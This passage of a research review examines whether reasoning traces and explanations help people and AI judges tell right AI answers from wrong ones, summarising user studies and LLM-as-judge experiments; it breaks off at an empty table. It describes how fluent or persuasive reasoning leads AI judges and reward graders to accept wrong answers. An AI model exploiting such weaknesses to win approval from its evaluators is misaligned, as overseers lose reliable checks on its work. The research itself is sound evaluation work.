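Palod and colleagues' results suggest that traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read a trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw the answer alone, but accepted wrong answers equally often. If traces had only made readers more willing to accept any answer, they would have accepted wrong answers more often too, about 70% of the time. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against an answer improved people's judgment.

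By d', people who saw traces did slightly better than people who saw arguments for and against, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The lower c indicates that trace readers became more willing to accept answers, but they also seem to have become better at recognising right ones. The researchers' conclusion better fits the explanation in favour, which produced the highest false acceptance rate. Even with that explanation, acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

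However, all of these differences are uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of traces on false acceptance would run from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The gain in d' of 0.42 would have a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could plausibly explain it. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made eight judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone. A study would need at least 80 people per group to reliably detect a gain of this size.

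### What readers already knew

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
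| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation in favour | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the solution did best when they saw only the answer, perhaps because they could compare it with their own. But there were few such cases: about 11 among trace readers and 35 among people who saw only the answer, based on the published percentages.

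That imbalance makes the answer alone look better in the overall results than it should. When the problems people thought they knew are excluded, about 47% of judgments were correct with the answer alone, and about 60% with either a trace or the arguments for and against. This 13-point gap is nearly twice the gap across all problems and is less likely to be due to chance. But guessing would have given 50%, so part of the gap comes from unusually poor judgments in the answer-only group. A new experiment would need to confirm the difference, since it appears only after dividing the data.

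### Traces that seemed helpful

Participants in this study also judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning helpful. After each judgment, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. But only 55.8% of their judgments were correct when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't.

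The published percentages make it possible to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers in each case:

| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | If helpful: right accepted | If helpful: wrong accepted | If unhelpful: right accepted | If unhelpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 56.5% | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| Explanation in favour | 83.0% | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
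| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Helpfulness was also a weak sign of correctness, because people found 62% of the traces for right answers helpful and 51% of those for wrong answers. That difference is too small to justify how much more often people accepted an answer when they found its trace helpful.

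But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so the ratings can't show that finding a trace helpful caused them to accept the answer. Someone who had already decided that an answer was right may have rated the reasoning as more helpful. Consistent with this, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which planted errors in reasoning, found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict.

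In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when the rating came first. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system based on Llama-4 Scout. They rated whether each cited source supported the system's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

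When the system was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they did not. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the system, compared with 23 of 25 if none seemed to. Physicians weren't assigned at random to see support, so these differences are still correlations.

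Apparent support was a much better sign of correctness in the medical study than apparent helpfulness was in the study of traces by Palod and colleagues. The medical system was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and 66% of the others. In the study of traces, the answer was right in 55% of the cases where the trace seemed helpful and 44% of those where it did not. Readers can reasonably rely on a sign as strong as apparent support was, even though it will sometimes mislead them.

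### Would easier traces be better?

Participants found the explanation in favour of the answer helpful most often and the trace least often, even though the model that wrote the explanation had not produced the answer. Participants in the study by Bhambri and colleagues also found summaries and post-hoc explanations easier to follow than R1's raw traces. Many readers find raw traces hard to follow, so the traces are not an especially good test of the effects of fluent text.

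*ReTrace* (2025) found that 18 participants understood traces better, and with less effort, in structured visual displays than as raw text. But understanding the steps better doesn't necessarily help people judge the answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, trace readers rejected 78% of the wrong answers when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Making every trace pleasant to read could make people less cautious, although no experiment here tested this.

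Showing arguments for and against an answer may be a safer way to make it easier to understand. Compared with showing the answer alone, this raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7. Koriat and colleagues similarly found that people became less overconfident after listing every reason they could think of for and against an answer.

The objections can be unfounded, though. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the arguments against its answer listed possible mistakes that R1 had not made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who knows no calculus can't tell whether such a warning applies.

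The better format also depends on how often the system is right. People who saw traces accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who saw arguments for and against. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 72% correct decisions with traces and 66% with arguments for and against. But if accepting a wrong answer were ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, traces would be better only if the system were right more than about 91% of the time.

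### Larger experiments

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten reasoning problems like those in the US law school admission test. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the system more than people who saw only its answer, but performed no better. People who saw the full trace performed worse. All three groups overestimated how well they had done.

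This is much more evidence than about 25 people per group can provide, and it counts against the optimistic interpretation of the science experiment. But the tasks were different. Many people can make progress on a law school reasoning problem by themselves, so a long trace may distract them from their own work. People who can't start a chemistry problem have less work of their own to be distracted from. The full trace also appeared before the answer, while the summary appeared beside it, so timing could explain some of the difference between the two formats.

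In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect what they know. In a preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged each new candidate before and after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some saw no reasoning, while others saw one or three paragraphs of it.

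For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both had only the scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the other scores. The researchers told them that the model did not have this score.

| Measure | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
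| Agreement with the model, participant has extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two phases, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Reasoning raised agreement with the model by about 4 points when people had good grounds to overrule it. The extra information also improved accuracy less when people saw reasoning. This doesn't prove that reasoning made the later decisions worse. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning modestly raised accuracy in the first phase, so people who saw it could have improved less and still ended up as accurate as those who didn't.

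Three paragraphs had about the same effect on agreement as one, whereas longer explanations made people more confident in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The two measures can differ because a person who already agrees with a recommendation can become surer of it without changing their decision.

The paragraphs were also rewritten versions of Gemini's reasoning. The researchers had a model turn that reasoning into a short narrative that supported the final decision, which would tend to leave out evidence against it. For example, two of the ten past candidates had identical scores for education and experience, but only one was hired. This shows that the two scores can't settle every case, but the sample reasoning doesn't mention it. The experiment therefore applies more directly to the polished summaries that many products show than to full traces.

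A later preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), compared several formats for presenting advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Some formats included explanations in ordinary language. The format changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Across all formats, they followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice.

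### Radiologists reading step-by-step explanations

Experts may be better able to use a reasoning trace because they can check it against what they know. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now a very old model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

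Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists' ability to evaluate the reasoning and correct the model's errors.

But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the share of cases it diagnosed correctly from 75% to 80%. One more correct diagnosis among 20 cases could by itself raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, which would be most of the 7.2-point difference.

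The researchers checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did significantly better. When they used only cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with only a diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. The second comparison is cleaner, but it uses fewer cases and may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

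The reasoning also did not clearly help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Their answer matched the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning. For those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation contained errors. The reasoning group did much better than the group with a list of five diagnoses, who often gave the model's first choice when it was wrong. That difference is stronger evidence of the list's drawbacks than of the benefits of showing reasoning.

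Radiologists also seem to have paid limited attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the model's diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time after seeing correct reasoning and 94.0% after seeing incorrect reasoning. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the mistakes, in which case their own expertise did more than the trace to protect them from error.

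### Signs of thinking and statements of certainty

Some displays of "thinking" contain nothing a reader can check. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. For five seconds before each reply, some saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to give expert, evidence-based guidance, and others saw one about emotional support. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every group.

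People described the chatbot with the expert statement as competent and trustworthy, and the one with the emotional statement as warm and caring. They found the chatbot without visible thinking less engaging and thought it put in less effort. The study didn't measure whether people could judge the quality of the advice, but it suggests that a display of thinking can influence trust even when it contains no reasons.

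Tone affects whether people accept an answer, and how confidently, even when the reasoning contains real steps. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with a short rationale, ending with a sentence that expressed certainty, one that expressed doubt, or neither. People accepted 96% of answers after an expression of certainty, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after an expression of doubt. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.96, 5.59 and 5.31, respectively, on a seven-point scale. The added sentences were unrelated to the answers' reliability, so these differences in confidence were unwarranted.

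Results did not differ significantly between people who saw the rationale at once, those who saw it after a delay and those who had to click a button to see it. Hiding reasoning behind a button may therefore do little to prevent excess trust, although an experiment with about 23 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. Every group had access to a rationale, so the experiment can't show how much trust the reasoning added.

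Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers in a study of 50 people and GPT-5. Participants rated their willingness to rely on step-by-step reasoning at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for a direct answer. All the answers in that part of the study were right, so greater trust was appropriate, but the ratings can't show whether people would have trusted wrong answers less.

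## Can people find the error in a well-written chain of reasoning?

People usually notice a false or contradictory statement in a short chain of reasoning, but they overlook most missing steps. Experts also make the opposite mistake, marking a correct AI answer wrong because their own solution contains an error.

Checking reasoning is a different task from accepting an answer, because a reader can correctly accept an answer without noticing an error in the reasoning behind it. To measure how well readers check reasoning, researchers insert a known error into a chain and ask readers whether they see one.

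### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Eunkyu Park and colleagues tested 800 American crowd workers. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a chain of thought about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. GPT-4V, now a very old model, wrote the chains. The researchers checked that they had no errors, then planted an error in some of them.

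The researchers created omissions by deleting a step that the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by rewriting a sentence to conflict with an earlier one, and inventions by adding a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

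| Chain | Reported an error | d' | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d' column, calculated from the reporting rates, measures how well people distinguished each kind of flawed chain from a clean one. By this measure, they were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other two kinds of error.

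People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read an error-free chain (3.12 compared with 3.23). Those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99. This gap doesn't prove that finding an error lowered their trust, since people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to report one.

### Do disputed moral verdicts explain the result?

People may say that reasoning contains an error only because they dislike its conclusion. Park and colleagues showed half the participants a verdict that matched the label in their scenario dataset, and the other half a verdict that conflicted with it. The table shows how often each group reported an error.

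| Chain | Verdict matches the label | Verdict conflicts with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A conflicting verdict made people more willing to report an error in every kind of chain, including clean ones, but no better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. For contradictions, sensitivity (d') was 1.88 when the verdict matched and 1.53 when it conflicted. That difference is uncertain because the 4% figure probably represents only a handful of people.

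Some of the 27% may have been right, because the same scenario could have two clean chains that reached opposite verdicts. If only one verdict is right, the other chain must contain a mistake, even if it omits, contradicts and invents nothing. It may, for example, give too much weight to one consideration.

Participants mostly agreed with the labelled verdicts, though. After clean chains, their agreement averaged 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it conflicted. Omissions were also the hardest error to find whether or not the verdict matched the label, so disagreement with the verdict can't explain why people missed them.

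A more serious limitation is that moral arguments have no agreed list of required steps. Suppose the argument is that a man is acting wrongly because he is taking someone else's umbrella. It omits the premise that taking people's things without permission is wrong, which hardly needs stating. It also omits the premise that he has no permission, which could decide the case. A reader may reasonably ignore the first gap, but it isn't always clear which gaps are safe to ignore.

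The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure for omissions. A reader could notice that a premise was missing and still answer that the reasoning contained no "factual or logical error". When the researchers gave an AI judge definitions of the three error types, it found 79% of omissions instead of 31% without raising more false alarms, but they didn't try this with people.

### Confident wording

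Park and colleagues also varied the tone of each chain by using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones. The versions differed in length by an average of only 1.5 tokens, so this experiment comes closer than most to changing tone alone.

People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains of reasoning, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no detectable effect on their agreement or trust. Confident wording therefore seems to have made people check less without making the conclusion more persuasive, an effect that measuring only trust would have missed.

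These percentages appear to include chains without errors, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed chains on average. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in any chain, without making them worse at recognising real ones. We can't tell from the overall percentages whether it affected their willingness to report errors or their ability to recognise them.

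In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a closing expression of certainty did make people accept more answers. The questions were factual, and people may have had weaker opinions about them than they do about a moral case.

### Why missing steps are hard to see

Suppose a model has to find every number x for which x² = 3x. It divides both sides by x, concludes that x = 3, and checks that 3² and 3 × 3 both equal 9. But x = 0 is also a solution. Dividing by x is valid only when x isn't zero, and its reasoning leaves out this condition.

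If the model had concluded that x = 4, the check would have exposed the mistake. Here the check succeeds, and no single sentence looks false. To find the problem, a reader has to notice that the division requires a condition the text doesn't establish.

A reader can check a false statement against the picture, a calculation or an earlier sentence. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs, which can take nearly as much effort as constructing it. People who only read the finished argument don't have to supply the steps themselves, just as they don't when they read an explanation of how a zip works.

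Readers also have good reason to tolerate gaps, because ordinary arguments routinely leave out obvious premises. Park and colleagues suggest that readers assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. This saves time when the step is obvious, but it also lets a doubtful premise pass unexamined.

Even expert reviewers can miss a missing assumption. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit of theorem statements from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal. In seven of the papers, AI models found that the statement was false as written because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, so specialists may have filled them in without noticing.

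But a gap isn't always an error. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They agreed that 26 were wrong. In the other three, the judge had flagged a missing case that appeared in a fuller published proof, but the experts decided the shorter proofs were correct without it.

### What this means for fluent text

Leaving out a step can shorten an argument without making it read less smoothly, whereas a contradiction can disrupt its flow. Two people reviewed a sample of the altered chains from the moral experiment and judged 97.5% of them still coherent. Readers who trust an argument because it is coherent may therefore catch some contradictions but few missing steps.

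Missed errors are a particular concern when a model summarises a reasoning trace. One summary of DeepSeek R1's work on an integral left out the steps in which R1 checked its rule. A shorter account may be easier to follow, but it gives the reader fewer places to find a mistake.

The moral experiment didn't compare well-written chains with clumsy versions of the same chains, so it doesn't show that good writing hides errors. Clumsy writing could make omissions even harder to find, because readers might be too busy working out the sentences to think about the argument.

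Omissions may also be the most common fault in real model reasoning. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine six models' explanations of 200 scenarios each, and reported that omissions accounted for roughly 56–68% of the chains. That may be a share of only the faulty chains, because in a smaller follow-up just 23% of GPT-5.2's chains contained any error. Even 23% may be too high, since an AI judge using the same definitions flagged 20% of chains that people had verified as clean.

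*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in an evaluation of AI-written medical notes. The omission rate was 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content. These rates may not apply to chains of thought, because clinical notes record information and don't have to include an argument for a conclusion.

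### The formats people prefer

People don't always prefer the format that most helps them check reasoning. Lim and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 study of 50 people. GPT-5 solved problems in school arithmetic, logic and factual research, presenting its reasoning in six formats. The researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some solutions. Participants then picked the step with the error, or said that there was none or that they couldn't tell.

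| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Picked the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| A plan, then a solution | 26% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
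| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| A general template, then a solution | 14% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

The last column counts only cases in which the participant picked a step in a flawed solution. Across all flawed solutions, participants located the error in 21 of 24 with plain reasoning (88%) and 12 of 24 with a plan (50%).

Plain reasoning had the fewest false alarms, but with counts this small, the difference between two in 26 and five in 26 could easily be due to chance. Its advantage in locating errors is more convincing, since a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would rarely arise by chance. A plan may spread one idea across two places, leaving readers who notice a problem unsure which step is wrong.

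Participants most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors and evaluating a solution critically. This format did help them locate errors, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate, so their preferences were only partly mistaken. Plain reasoning was nearly as popular overall as the top choice.

In every format, participants suspected an error in more than 90% of the flawed solutions. This is a much better result than in the moral experiment, but the task was easier because each participant saw the same problem solved in all six formats, some correct and some flawed, and could compare them. Someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot has no correct version to compare it with.

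Participants also found it easier to locate an error than to understand it. With plain reasoning, those who found the right step identified the type of error in only 10 of 21 cases. None of the planted errors was a missing step, and the solutions averaged only about four steps, so the study provides little evidence about omissions or long traces.

### Long chains and expert readers

In a long trace, readers first have to work out which steps matter. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested this with 80 people and 50 multiple-choice questions about which parts of a reasoning text depended on which others. Participants averaged 29% correct. People with a background in science or engineering did no better, nor did people who spent longer on a question.

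This makes checking harder, because a reader who misjudges what the conclusion depends on may examine the wrong steps. Even with four-step solutions, participants in Lim and colleagues' study agreed only modestly about which step was most important.

None of these studies gave experts long traces with planted errors. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *First Proof Second Batch*. In June, they asked 30 mathematicians to referee AI-written proofs. Four AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had produced 39 solutions, each up to 12 pages long, to ten research problems. Two or three specialists reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

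The referees often found that the routine parts of a proof were meticulously detailed but the hardest steps were brief. The justification for a crucial result was sometimes just "standard arguments", and sometimes a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. A reader who judged these proofs by their general level of detail would have been reassured by the detail in the routine parts, where checking was least needed.

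One proof, about the long-term behaviour of a random process, needed a property to hold from every starting point. It cited a theorem that guarantees the property only from almost every starting point, and the exceptions could matter. All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues judged that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate", because the step was marked as the key point in the proof and then appeared to be settled by a citation.

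So specialists can find serious errors in long, confident arguments. But nobody planted these errors, so we can't tell how many the referees missed. The referees also had advantages that most users lack, including expertise in the exact subject and colleagues reviewing the same work.

A proof could be hard to follow and still be correct. All three referees judged one solution to a lattice problem mathematically correct, but one of them found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and unexplained.

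Wrong proofs waste readers' time, so in the project's third round an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page received zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). In the results, released in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten problems, and the best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine.

### When the expert is wrong

As models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the errors people report will be false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains contain a contradiction, and readers report errors at the average rates in the moral experiment. They would flag about 35 of the 50 flawed chains and about 147 of the other 950, so roughly four out of five reports would be false alarms.

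Experts can also miss errors in their own reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

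The initial marking compared the model's final answers with the experts', so the experts had not evaluated its reasoning. The researchers mistakenly treated disagreement with the expert as an error by the model. A person who solves a problem alone and then rejects an AI's answer because it differs from their own makes the same assumption.

An invented example shows how risky that assumption becomes with a strong model. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems and an expert on 96%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 problems, only the model would be right about 39 times, and only the expert about 19 times. When they disagreed, the model would be right about two-thirds of the time.

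In a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent model failures across six sets of test questions. Only 19 were clear errors by the model. In 194 cases, the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, usually because an automated system didn't recognise an equivalent formula.

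Some of the faulty questions left out necessary information. One question about the energy of a system of interacting spins didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always used one of them could easily overlook the omission and mark a valid answer wrong.

Both physics studies would mostly have missed the opposite mistake, a wrong answer marked correct. Chandra and colleagues rechecked answers that disagreed with the experts', and for four of the six question sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only answers that a grader had rejected. If a model's answer and the official solution contained the same mistake, the answer would have passed, and nobody would have had a reason to check it.

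## Are AI judges swayed by fluent reasoning?

AI judges usually accept more answers when they also see supporting reasoning, and many of the extra answers are wrong. Some stronger judges resist this or even become stricter, but in one experiment a capable model's reasoning led every judge to accept far more wrong answers.

### Why models judge other models

Checking AI answers takes people a long time. In Feng, Wang and colleagues' *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graduate-level researchers needed an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers when the answers varied widely in quality, and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. Developers therefore use language models as judges to measure how good AI systems are, to supply rewards during training, and to choose which of several answers a user sees. If reasoning can sway a judge that supplies rewards, training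 may favour convincing errors, as it can with human raters who can't check the answers.

An AI judge receives a question and either one answer to accept or reject, or two answers to compare. It may also receive the reasoning trace that led to an answer, or an explanation of the answer. It often has no correct answer to check against.

### The same answers with and without a trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten AI judges in April 2026. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. Each judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with Qwen3-8B's full reasoning trace. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

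The table shows six of the judges, without and with the trace. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Agreement with the truth | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 54.0% → 41.4% | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
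| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 79.4% → 52.8% | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning trace. A trace can start from a mistake and still be consistent. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in a Green Day music video was. It put the song on the wrong album, identified the girl as a fan called Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly, and described Kessel's connection with the band.

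A trace can also expose a mistake. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but it wrote in its trace that some sources might give 1957, which is the right answer. A judge that saw only "1958" wouldn't have had this warning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged more answers correctly when it saw the reasoning traces, mainly because it rejected more answers, both right and wrong. It accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. This improved its accuracy overall because three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If half had been right, seeing the traces would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%, assuming the same acceptance rates.

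None of the ten judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d'. The drops in d' for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop for GLM-4-Z1-32B is not. Traces therefore seem to have changed how readily the strong judges accepted answers, and to have made at least one weak judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

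On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 87% of wrong answers when it saw traces, up from 40% without them. Its agreement with the truth still rose, from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94% of the answers were right and it accepted nearly every answer. A judge that accepted everything would have scored 94%. In a smaller test on harder maths problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, traces lowered agreement for five of six judges. GPT-4o's fell from 95.7% to 90.0%.

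These results are harder to interpret because a judge that rates an answer as probably right has to output "uncertain", which counts as a rejection. Claude's use of "certain" also varied for no obvious reason. Without traces, it accepted 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 14.0% of Qwen3-14B's, although Qwen3-14B was right more often. The judges also had to give their verdict without reasoning first, a restriction that many AI judges used in practice don't have.

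### Judging their own answers

Tu and colleagues also had three models answer a question and immediately judge their own answer. Qwen3-8B marked 61.4% of its answers as certain. When it acted as an outside judge of its own answers, it accepted 61.7% with the reasoning trace and 53.7% without it. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-14B were 71.5%, 70.9% and 60.2%.

These two models showed no clear sign of favouring their own reasoning over someone else's. Qwen3-32B accepted 79.5% of its own answers. As an outside judge, it accepted 83.9% with the trace and 85.1% without it, so the trace made little difference for that model. The models did not judge their own answers without having reasoned first, so the test can't show how much their reasoning raised their certainty. It also measures what a model reports, not the rise in answer-token probability after reasoning.

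### Irrelevant sentences

To test whether fluency itself sways judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, including that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted on a question set where 44.8% of the answers were right.

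| Judge | Original trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | Mostly false statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the natural fluency of a trace helps to mislead judges, but their test didn't isolate fluency. The inserted sentences were all grammatical and easy to read, but they made the traces less relevant and less coherent. A judge could reasonably suspect that a model had malfunctioned if it started listing facts about the Earth and the human skeleton.

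The lower acceptance rates don't show better judgment either. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of answers when the true statements came first, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect. Qwen3-8B accepted fewer answers than it did with true statements, while GPT-4o accepted slightly more.

### Newer judges and questions about images

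*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) separates supportive content from fluent text more clearly. In its experiment, 14 judges assessed GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Of these answers, 84 were correct and 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer alone, with the model's chain of thought, or with a post-hoc explanation.

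On average, the chain of thought raised judges' acceptance of wrong answers from 58% to 71% and of right answers from 77% to 88%. Judges became more willing to accept answers (c fell by 0.45), but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect. Post-hoc explanations had similar effects.

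Some of these changes were complete reversals. After calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted it 36–39% of the time when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given generic text that resembled an explanation but offered no specific support.

Across all answers, the generic text made judges slightly less likely to accept one, and a chain of thought from a different question made them much less likely to. The judges evidently responded to reasons for the particular answer, even when those reasons conflicted with the image, rather than to any well-formed text. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better on average than a plain explanation.

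The effect varied between judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on the questions | Wrong answers accepted, without → with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
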